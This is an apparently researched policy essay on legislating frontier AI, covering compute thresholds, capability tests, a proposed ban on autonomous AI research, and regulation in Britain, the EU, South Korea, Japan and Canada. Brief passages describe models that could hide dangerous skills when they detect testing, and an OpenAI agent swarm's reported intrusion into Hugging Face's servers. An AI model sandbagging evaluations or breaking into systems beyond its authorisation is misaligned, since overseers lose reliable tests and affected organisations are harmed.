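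Agreeing on which systems a law should cover is harder. Software that ranks job applicants or scans faces can do serious harm even if it falls far below the thresholds in the frontier bills, so the human rights committee would classify systems by risk instead. If there is time for only one bill, critics of frontier rules would protect the people AI is harming now before trying to prevent the irreversible disaster that supporters want to address first.

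The Commons business committee wants a regulator that can deal with frontier developers, whereas the human rights committee wants one body to oversee AI in general and act as the public's main point of contact. That body would need caseworkers and discrimination lawyers as well as people who can tell whether a model is about to become dangerous. It could employ both, but thousands of individual complaints might leave it little time for rare, severe risks. Two separate regulators would avoid this problem but would leave some of the fragmentation that the human rights committee wants to end.

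## Can a law define what it forbids?

Bans, testing duties and shutdown powers all need to define which AI they apply to. A statute can do this by the computing power used to train a model, by what the model can do, or by what people are doing and why. None of these fits superintelligence neatly. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the British government, told the UK Parliament in November 2025 that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around superintelligence, but that people must take the possibility seriously.

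A loose definition does more harm in a criminal ban than in a reporting rule. If a reporting rule covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer has to file an unnecessary form, whereas the same mistake in a criminal ban could send an engineer to prison. If the ban fails to cover the system it was meant to stop, its supporters do not expect to have a chance to correct the mistake.

### Counting training operations

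The simplest test is the number of operations used to train a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would cover any model above 10<sup>26</sup>. California's SB 53 uses the same figure and, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, counts any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). New York's amended law also counts "reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that a model could therefore cross the threshold after its original training run had ended. South Korea has a compute threshold too, and the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

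A developer can estimate the count before training starts. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI, the European Commission (2025) gives an approximate formula for large language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the text and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

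Training a hypothetical model with 300 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a law with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not cover it. Training the same model on 60 trillion tokens takes about 1.08 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the law would apply. The two versions would probably have much the same abilities.

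Deciding which operations to count is harder than adding them up. Suppose the developer of the 40-trillion-token version had another model of the same size write 50 trillion tokens of synthetic data, then trained on the best tenth and discarded the rest. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and brings the total to 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The Commission would count all the added operations, including those spent on the discarded text, unless the synthetic data was publicly available. The Californian and New York definitions do not mention synthetic data, so whether the model exceeds the threshold could depend on the counting method.

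The Commission also accepts estimates with an error margin of up to 30%. If American regulators allowed the same margin, the developer of the 60-trillion-token version could honestly report 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the law would not apply.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time. In a "mixture of experts", a router sends each token to a few blocks of parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the computation a model needs depends on its active parameters, while the amount of knowledge it can store depends on the total. The formula should therefore use the active number. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a Chinese model with 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for the main training run. Using the total instead would give 9.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>,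 about 30 times too many.

The next version, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Its main training run would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2's, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Yet Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) placed it alongside the best American models in July. A law that relied on compute alone could easily leave out such a model.

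Counting operations still appeals to legislators because outsiders can check the count. The Commission's alternative method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed the developer used. On its figures, 25,000 H100 chips working at half their top speed would take about three months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A data centre operator would notice a customer using that many chips for that long, whatever the customer said the model was for.

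### Getting more from less compute

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing power for a model's main training run as for the training that followed. New techniques for teaching models to reason then made the later training much more productive. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that these techniques could cut the computing power needed for the main run roughly tenfold for the same performance. GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, although it was better at coding and many other tasks. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's main run would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations if it had followed the pattern of earlier releases.

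A tenfold cut in computation would bring a model from 10<sup>27</sup> operations down to the American threshold. Chinese developers have a particular reason to seek such cuts because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Epoch AI called its tenfold figure a rough estimate and expected training compute to start growing again, because developers would soon exhaust the easy gains from later training. If so, training compute will remain a fair guide to which models are the most advanced. It will be a worse guide to which are dangerous, because smaller models catch up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concluded that any ability that appeared at the frontier would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

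Developers can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. Suppose the hypothetical 300-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a 30-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a fiftieth of the American threshold. New York's original law would have covered it anyway, because the definition quoted in A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* included models distilled from frontier models. The legislature removed that clause in March 2026. The Commission would count the 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations the large model used to write the text, if the text was private, but not the operations used to train the large model. The total of 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> is below even the European threshold.

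A training threshold also does not count the computation a model uses when it runs. A developer can improve results by letting a model work longer on a problem or by running many copies together. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* treats this as a separate way to scale AI, alongside bigger models and more data. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, but the computation counted toward the threshold would have been the same with only one.

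A fixed compute threshold misses some dangerous models, and it will cover more and more ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the European threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that 10 notable models would exceed the American threshold by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

Legislators can let someone else update a law's definition, but they differ on who that should be. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state regulator set the threshold from 2027, according to the California State Assembly. The European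 Commission can designate a model that hasn't reached the threshold on other grounds, such as the size of the model or its training data, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

### Measuring what a model can do

European law also has a capability test, which covers models whose abilities "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The threshold rises with the technology, so it doesn't go out of date. It works for deciding which developers to supervise, but it would be a poor basis for a ban, because the best model of any year would be illegal however safe it was.

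A ban needs a fixed description of what it forbids. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill describes superintelligence as AI that can operate on its own for long periods, match or exceed human thinking across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. That bill only requires officials to study such systems, so they can work out the details as they go. The Sanders–Casar bill uses similar terms to create a crime, and a court would have to decide which domains count, since a system might prove theorems better than any mathematician but be very bad at running a restaurant.

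In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko recommended a definition from Google DeepMind that ranks AI on five levels, starting with the intelligence of an unskilled person (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). The scale helps people compare systems, but someone would still have to choose the tests that place a model on it.

ControlAI has used two different definitions, neither of which compares AI with human intelligence. Its draft ban covers AI that could seriously damage national security by neutralising authorities such as the police. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A hacking tool that could paralyse police communications only when a person ordered it to might fall under the draft ban but not under the amendment, because it would not act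 autonomously.

The draft ban depends on what a system could do, regardless of what it would try to do, so Thorstad's doubts about whether AI would seek power don't affect it. Even a perfectly obedient system would be illegal if it had the prohibited abilities.

These abilities can be measured only once there is a model to test, but SB 1047 tried to intervene earlier. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required a developer to be able to shut a model down until it could determine that the model was safe, allowing a margin for safety and for the effects of later modifications. Developers can extrapolate from smaller models, but some skills improve suddenly. The bill responded to this uncertainty by requiring a precaution, which is easier to justify than a prison sentence.

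The British draft would put more weight on expert opinion. An improvement in one of the skills it lists, such as hacking, would count as "material" if a person with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase on the evidence available at the time. Official test results could be used as evidence but would not be conclusive. Once a court accepted that such an improvement had happened, it would presume a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. Each side at a trial would bring its own expert, and the verdict would depend heavily on which one the jury believed.

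Capability tests are less reliable if models can detect that they are being tested. A model that can hack into banks would pass if it held back whenever its surroundings looked artificial. The draft allows tests to be kept secret from the developer, but the model could still detect them. A model that does break in during a test has shown that it can, so capability tests can justify stopping a model more easily than they can clear one. Testers could also retrain a copy of the model to bring out hidden skills, or examine the model's internal workings, but neither method is yet reliable enough to prove that a skill is absent.

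### Where coding assistance becomes automated research

Defining the ban by activity avoids some of these problems, because inspectors can check what a company's staff did. The most important precursor is automated AI research. ControlAI's draft would ban it where AI systems have "material autonomy", which depends on whether a person has specified or approved the aims, designs and methods before each material stage.

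Ordinary coding assistance should be safe under this wording, but the boundary is not obvious. Imagine a researcher who uses AI agents to help build her company's next model:

- She asks an agent to fix a bug in the training code. She has already chosen the method, so this is legal.
- She approves a plan for an agent to try 50 settings overnight and start a training run with the best one. The agent has influenced the method, but this is probably legal if the whole search counts as one stage.
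- She tells 20 agents to make the model better at mathematics and reads their report on Friday. The agents have chosen the ideas and the experiments without her approval, so she has probably committed an offence.
- The agents send her 200 research plans a day, and she approves each after a few seconds. On a literal reading, this is legal.

The last case is a serious loophole. Under the draft's definition of dangerous skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count, but the clause on automated research has no such exclusion. Parliament could add one. It would also need to define a material stage and correct a cross-reference, because the subsection defining material autonomy refers to itself instead of to the description of automated research.

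The draft also covers AI that designs specialised hardware for AI. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Kimi K3 designed a chip from its architecture to the final checks, and the chip produced more than 8,700 tokens a second in simulation. Under the draft, the same work in Britain could have been legal if people at Moonshot had approved each stage of the design. Without that approval, it might have been an offence, even though the result was a small demonstration chip that no one would consider close to superintelligence.

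Companies already use AI to build their next models, so a ban of this kind would immediately affect how they work. An inspector could at least check compliance using the logs, which would show what the agents did, who approved it and how long that person spent reading the plan.

Other activities, such as building a data centre, are easier to recognise without an expert's help. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. But the moratorium would also block sites that had nothing to do with superintelligence, and companies could go on training models in their existing data centres.

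### Forbidding something nobody has built

No superintelligence exists for a prosecutor to present as evidence. Supporters of a ban think that if one did exist, it would probably be too late for a trial, so the law has to target preparation. English law already punishes attempts, including attempts at crimes that turn out to be impossible, so prosecutors would not necessarily have to prove that a company could have succeeded in building one.

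Prosecutors would have to prove what the company was trying to build, which ControlAI's definition makes difficult. Several companies say they want superintelligence, but none says it wants a system that can neutralise the police. An executive could truthfully claim to have been aiming for a brilliant scientific assistant under human control. The draft rules out good intentions as a defence, but prosecutors would still have to show that the intended system met the definition. They would often find it easier to prove recklessness, or to charge the company with automated AI research, which is a separate offence.

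Arms-control treaties can ban things that are hard to define by specifying the purpose they may not serve. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents, without listing them, in types and quantities "that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so it also covers germs nobody has discovered yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes the same approach to toxic chemicals and adds lists of particular substances for inspectors to look for. A similar rule for superintelligence would exempt the companies that a ban is aimed at, because they say their purpose is peaceful. Sanders and Casar compare the prison sentences they propose to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but American law also defines an atomic weapon partly by the device's purpose.

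Biosafety rules face a problem closer to that of AI research. American funding policy has asked scientists and their institutions to judge, before an experiment, whether it could reasonably be expected to make a germ more dangerous. Experts disagree about borderline experiments, but the main penalty for misjudging one is the loss of research funding rather than prison.

Britain has also banned something before anyone had done it. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the existing law, which defined an embryo by fertilisation, did not cover cloned embryos. Within weeks, Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The new law did not have to define a clone, because it forbade a step that anyone trying to clone a baby would have to take. Nobody knows whether building superintelligence also requires a particular step that a law could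 forbid. Automated AI research is the most likely candidate, but a company might instead build superintelligence by training ever larger models under close human supervision.

### Matching the definition to the penalty

A compute threshold is good enough for a duty to report or to submit a model for testing. Officials can use it to decide which models to examine, and covering a harmless model places a fairly small burden on its developer. It could also support a temporary pause like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, though mistakes would do more harm the longer the pause lasted. It is a poor basis for a permanent ban, because it would forbid many useful models while clever developers avoided the ban by staying below the threshold.

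A capability test can support an order to stop a particular model, because officials can point to something the model has done. The term "superintelligence" alone is too vague to support a long prison sentence. The best basis for a criminal ban is a narrow description of conduct, such as letting AI run a research programme without meaningful human approval. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a developer had committed ControlAI's broader offence of materially improving a dangerous skill, so it would work better as a duty to take precautions.

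Better tests would strengthen the case for a ban based on capability if they showed that researchers could predict a large model's dangerous skills before training it, and that the model could not hide those skills afterwards. The case for a compute threshold would be stronger if small models stopped catching up with large ones. The case for banning automated research would be weaker if requiring human approval did little to slow AI progress, because companies could then obey the law and still improve AI almost as fast.

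## Can one country legislate alone?

The AI companies a parliament wants to regulate are usually in another country. Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, therefore fears that a national law would bind almost nobody and could make Britain lose access to the best models. Liam Byrne thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds's two fears are in tension, because a law that bound nobody would give no company a reason to leave. Developers would withdraw only if complying cost them more than their British customers were worth. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much regulation they would accept to stay in Britain.

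### How often developers hold models back

The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares each model's release in the United States with its release in the European Union and the United Kingdom, and gives the most likely reason for any gap, based on public sources. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States.

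The study counts 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both markets. It tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. So regulation does sometimes keep models out of a market, as Reynolds says.

But data protection law was mostly responsible, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video were affected more than text-only models. Meta, which has huge amounts of personal data, had the highest rates, with about 26% of its releases affected in the EU and 15% in the UK. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and that its chatbots for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United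 States.

Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although European software developers could build on the model from the same day as American ones. Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites the 7% figure as evidence that regulation is already slowing British access, but that figure is an eight-year average, and the problem had largely disappeared by this spring.

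Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes this to European regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to explain how it applied to language models. This suggests that how officials apply a law can matter as much as its wording. A frontier AI bill that gave a regulator two years to decide what counted as an adequate test might keep out more models than a stricter bill with clear tests.

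These delays do not directly test Reynolds's prediction, because they involve data protection rules, not safety rules. Safety rules may be easier to comply with, since the leading developers already run safety tests, whereas a company cannot easily undo training a model on personal data. A compulsory test before release could still cause delays. The causes of the delays are also uncertain, since a company that dislikes a law may blame it for a delay that also had other causes. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, said policymakers should take delays into account when designing AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). That is good advice for any bill, but it leaves open whether the protection justifies the delay.

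### Losing access without passing a law

GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle to European access to AI models than European regulation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators saw June's action against two Anthropic models as the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to a running AI model. Earlier controls had covered chip shipments and transfers of model weights. The episode showed that Washington can cut off foreign users of a commercial model at any time, without notice. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that Ha Jung-woo, a senior AI adviser to South Korea's president, concluded that such controls could return and that his country must keep building its own models.

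Some governments treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against being cut off. A country can keep the models it has already downloaded, but *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that Beijing could stop the release of later ones.

In September, Britain's AI Security Institute found out how little control it has. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model for testing. One model it restricted was Claude Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that the White House changed its mind after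 lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher calls the original instruction an order, but The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes it as a request.

Some British officials fear that a new regulator would put this early access at risk. But the institute lost access in September even though Britain had no AI regulator. Supporters of legislation can reasonably conclude that holding back did little to protect that access. Ministers can reply that access depends on goodwill in Washington, which a law could reduce.

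Suppose that in September British law had already required the institute to test every frontier model before it went on sale. To satisfy both governments, developers would have had to keep their new models out of Britain until Washington relented. Reynolds's warning is most convincing in this case. But the problem would have arisen from a conflict between governments, and Parliament could provide for it by letting ministers waive the test temporarily.

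### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) called the country the first to set formal safety requirements for frontier AI. The EU's duties for the most capable models had applied since August 2025, although the European Commission could not yet enforce them.

The Korean act covers three kinds of AI. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it and label some of what it produces. "High-impact" AI must meet extra safety requirements. According to CSET's translation of the act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), this category ranges from drinking water and nuclear plants to loan decisions, hiring and the grading of schoolchildren. The third kind, which the government calls high-performance AI, is close to frontier AI.

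A model falls into the third group if its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, though officials also consider whether it uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect people's fundamental rights. Its operator may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, according to Cooley (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) adds that the operator must send the results of its safety work to the science ministry. Baker Botts summarised a draft of the detailed rules, which added duties to manage incidents. The act does not require official approval before a developer releases a model.

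The threshold is ten times the European one, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected it to cover very few models. The Asia Business Daily reported that no model in the world met it in September 2025. Epoch AI's projections suggest that several now do.

The ministry has barely begun to enforce the AI Basic Act. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says that officials will generally put off investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as a death. Even then, the law caps fines at 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. South Korea's experience therefore doesn't yet show how companies respond when a country of its size enforces costly rules, though it does show that a law with light duties need not drive them away. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter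 FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, reports that OpenAI and Google were among the foreign platforms covered by new Korean consumer protection guidelines in November, ten months after the act took effect.

At an event in Seoul in November, Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee spoke about other gaps in the act. Kim (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, reported criticism that the act doesn't make clear who owes which duties, and gives victims too little help when an AI agent acts on its own and causes an accident. The government intends to amend the act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except on defence and security, which the act doesn't cover and which will get separate legislation (Kim's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*, 2026).

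### Japan

Japan's parliament passed a much lighter law, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The act set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. Companies have a general duty to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give advice or guidance. The act contains no fines or compute threshold, and it gives nobody the power to stop a model.

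This law gives foreign developers almost no reason to avoid Japan. It gives the government a formal basis for asking questions, which can be useful when companies value their relations with officials. It would be much less useful against a developer that refused to answer, which is the situation that legislators worried about loss of control want a law to address.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding of the three, and it applies to any general-purpose model that a company offers in the EU, wherever the company trained it. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses a systemic risk, the developer must also:

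- test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce the risks it could create across the EU
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft

These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

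GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. Its data cover only ten months of the new duties and none of the period since enforcement began, and its researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo 2026). Most leading developers agreed to work with the Commission. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its code of practice, which sets out one way to meet the duties. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the act.

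Compliance has been patchy. When enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that OpenAI had published a training-data summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the summaries it assessed mentioned any data source involved in current lawsuits over AI training. Here the companies have stayed without fully complying, an outcome that gets little attention in the British debate. Byrne's side should probably worry about this more than about withdrawal, because a parliament can easily pass a law that foreign companies only partly follow.

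Open-weight models are harder to regulate. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that the act exempts them from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk. CEPS also describes Chinese open models as less well protected against misuse and harder for Western regulators to reach. If a developer in China publishes weights online and sells nothing in Europe, the Commission can in theory fine it, but there may be no European office to visit or revenue to seize.

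### Reaching a company abroad

A parliament can regulate a foreign developer most directly by making safety a condition of sale, as governments already do with cars and medicines. It would be claiming authority only over what a laboratory in San Francisco offers to people in the parliament's country, not over the laboratory itself. The condition can even cover how a company developed its model, for example by requiring evidence that it contained its tests properly. But the condition does not apply if the company never sells the model in that country.

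Officials also need somebody to deal with. South Korea makes large foreign AI companies without a Korean office appoint a domestic representative. A lawyer's guide, *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (Lee Soo-kyung, 2026), explains that a company must do so if it meets any one of four tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million)
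- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over three months
- a previous fine for ignoring an official order to stop or correct a violation

IAPP considered the $6.6 million threshold exceptionally high, but a frontier developer earns that much very quickly. The representative submits the company's safety results and serves as the ministry's contact. The law treats the representative's violations as the company's own, so a company cannot blame an agent in Seoul for false paperwork. The EU also requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, with some exceptions for open models.

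A country can also regulate AI developers indirectly, through their customers. A hospital or an energy company has to obey local regulators, who can require it to buy only from suppliers that meet certain standards. British law already lets financial regulators oversee outside technology firms whose failure could threaten the financial system. An October amendment to Britain's cyber security bill would take a similar approach to AI developers that supply essential services. Supplier rules work well for businesses that officials already supervise, but they do little about a model that millions of people use at home.

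All of these depend on sanctions serious enough to matter to a company. A developer with no Korean office and worldwide revenue of $20 billion would owe a flat 20 million won, or about $13,000, if it failed to appoint a representative in South Korea. If it broke its duties under the EU's AI Act, the Commission could fine it up to $600 million, about 45,000 times as much. A government that cannot collect such a fine can still stop public bodies from buying the developer's products or order the developer to stop selling them. But a sales ban would cause the loss of access that Reynolds fears, so a small country may hesitate to impose one, and the developer will know about that hesitation.

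### Asking for what companies already do

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a GovAI study of British AI regulation, takes Reynolds's worry seriously, warning that companies may leave Britain if the law demands things they do not already do. A larger market can impose stricter rules, and companies often apply European rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making several. According to the study, this "Brussels effect" is more likely for AI than a similar effect from British rules. The paper therefore recommends that Britain align its rules with EU requirements and with the safety commitments that leading developers made voluntarily at a 2024 summit in Seoul. oliritchie likewise suggests that those commitments could supply most of the content of a British testing law.

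This approach answers much of the objection about access. A company that already assesses risks for Brussels and reports incidents in California would gain little by leaving Britain to avoid similar duties. Each new law should also cost companies less to follow as more countries pass similar ones. Australia is now moving towards compulsory risk assessments and incident reports, according to Kim's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026).

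A country that copies the rules of large markets asks only for what companies already do, so it will not make them do much more. It would still turn companies' promises into legal duties and give its own officials a right to information they can now only request. It could not ban superintelligence this way, because no large market has such a ban to copy.

### The G20, the Paris Call and the United Nations

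Ministers who doubt the value of a national law usually say they would prefer an international one. For Britain, that would be the Manchester Compact, which Andy Burnham hopes to negotiate during its G20 presidency in 2027.

The G20 has the right members for this, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and South Korea. As president, Britain will set the agenda and write the first drafts. But the G20 works by consensus and its statements are not binding, so either the United States or China could weaken or block the text. Butcher reports that President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves and presided over the signing of an industry agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His position may be shifting. The Straits Times reported that his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving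 their models. Incident reporting may therefore be the easiest part of a compact to agree on, while compulsory testing may be one of the hardest.

A smaller group has already made a declaration. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to have models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. Global News questioned what the declaration could achieve in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (2026).

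The Paris Call could help a little, since a working system of shared alerts might have shortened the time OpenAI took to tell Australia about its agent's intrusion. But it sets no deadlines, so a company could wait just as long and still claim to have met its commitments. It also sets no common limit on risk, and nobody has defined when testing is "appropriate". The United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

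On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His deadline falls near the end of Britain's G20 presidency, so negotiators could use a G20 agreement to prepare for a UN one. UN talks would give a say to the many countries that use frontier AI but don't develop it, though they would also bring in many more governments with their own objections. A year is very short for a treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate. By November 2027 countries are more likely to have a political declaration and perhaps a plan for an oversight body than binding limits on any developer.

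### What a parliament can add

Governments negotiate treaties, but legislators can influence what governments ask for. For decades the US Congress passed trade laws that set negotiating aims for the president and, in return, promised to vote on the agreement without amending it. ControlAI's draft ban includes a duty to seek a treaty, and a legislature could add specific aims, such as mutual inspection of large data centres. Ministers would then find it harder to cite international talks as a reason for delay if no serious talks were taking place.

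Legislators also have some power at the end of a negotiation. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty, although presidents often avoid this by making other kinds of agreement. In Britain, ministers must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the Commons can delay ratification repeatedly by voting against it. Canadian governments show treaties to the House of Commons as a matter of policy, but do not need its approval to ratify them. In all three countries, an AI treaty that required inspections of private companies would probably also need domestic legislation. Legislators could pass it in advance, so that inspections could start soon after countries reached a deal.

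One option is a law that takes effect only when other countries adopt similar rules. Britain's Parliament could pass a compulsory testing law now and delay its start until enough partners had joined. Companies would then have no reason to leave Britain early, and foreign negotiators would know that Britain could keep its side of a bargain.

Much would depend on which countries, and how many, must join before the rules take effect. The treaty banning all nuclear tests needs 44 named countries to ratify it, and it has still not entered into force 30 years after countries began signing, partly because the United States and China have not ratified. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries, so it could take effect in 1997 before Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile, had ratified. It also restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries outside the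 treaty, which gave American chemical companies a reason to lobby for ratification.

If a British law could take effect only after the United States joined, the United States could block it. Parliament could instead have the law take effect once countries with a certain share of the market had joined. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea together have roughly 735 million people, more than twice the population of the United States, and developers would find it much harder to leave all five markets than to leave Britain alone. This approach would suit testing and incident reporting, which protect people even if some countries stay out. It would suit a ban on superintelligence less well, because a ban among those five would not stop development in the United States and China.

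## Canada: from a failed AI bill to a cross-party statement

Canada tried and failed to pass a general AI law. The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the privacy rules for businesses. ChatGPT came out more than five months later, so AIDA's drafters were thinking mainly of software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, not of general-purpose models.

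### What AIDA would have required

Under AIDA, a company would first have had to work out whether its AI system was "high-impact". If it was, the company would have had to:

- identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased results
- monitor whether its precautions worked
- publish a plain-language description of the system
- tell the minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to

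The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Courts could have fined a company that broke its duties up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. For the worst offences, such as releasing a system that the company knew was likely to seriously hurt people and that then did, the maximum rose to C$25 million or 5% of revenue, and individuals could have gone to prison for almost five years.

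AIDA would have let the minister stop a dangerous system, a power similar to what some British and American legislators now want. But the bill defined harm as injury, property damage or financial loss to an individual. If an AI agent had broken into a company's servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the minister could have stopped it only if individuals were also at risk of harm.

The House of Commons industry committee began hearing witnesses on the bill in autumn 2023, and the witnesses found many faults in AIDA. It left "high-impact" to be defined in regulations that officials expected to take about two years, so MPs did not know which systems they were voting to regulate. The AI commissioner would have been an official in the industry department, which also promotes the AI industry. AIDA did not apply to federal government institutions, and its definition of harm left out damage to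 groups or to democracy. Indigenous organisations, unions and civil liberties groups complained that ministers had barely consulted anyone before introducing it. Many businesses thought it too vague to plan for.

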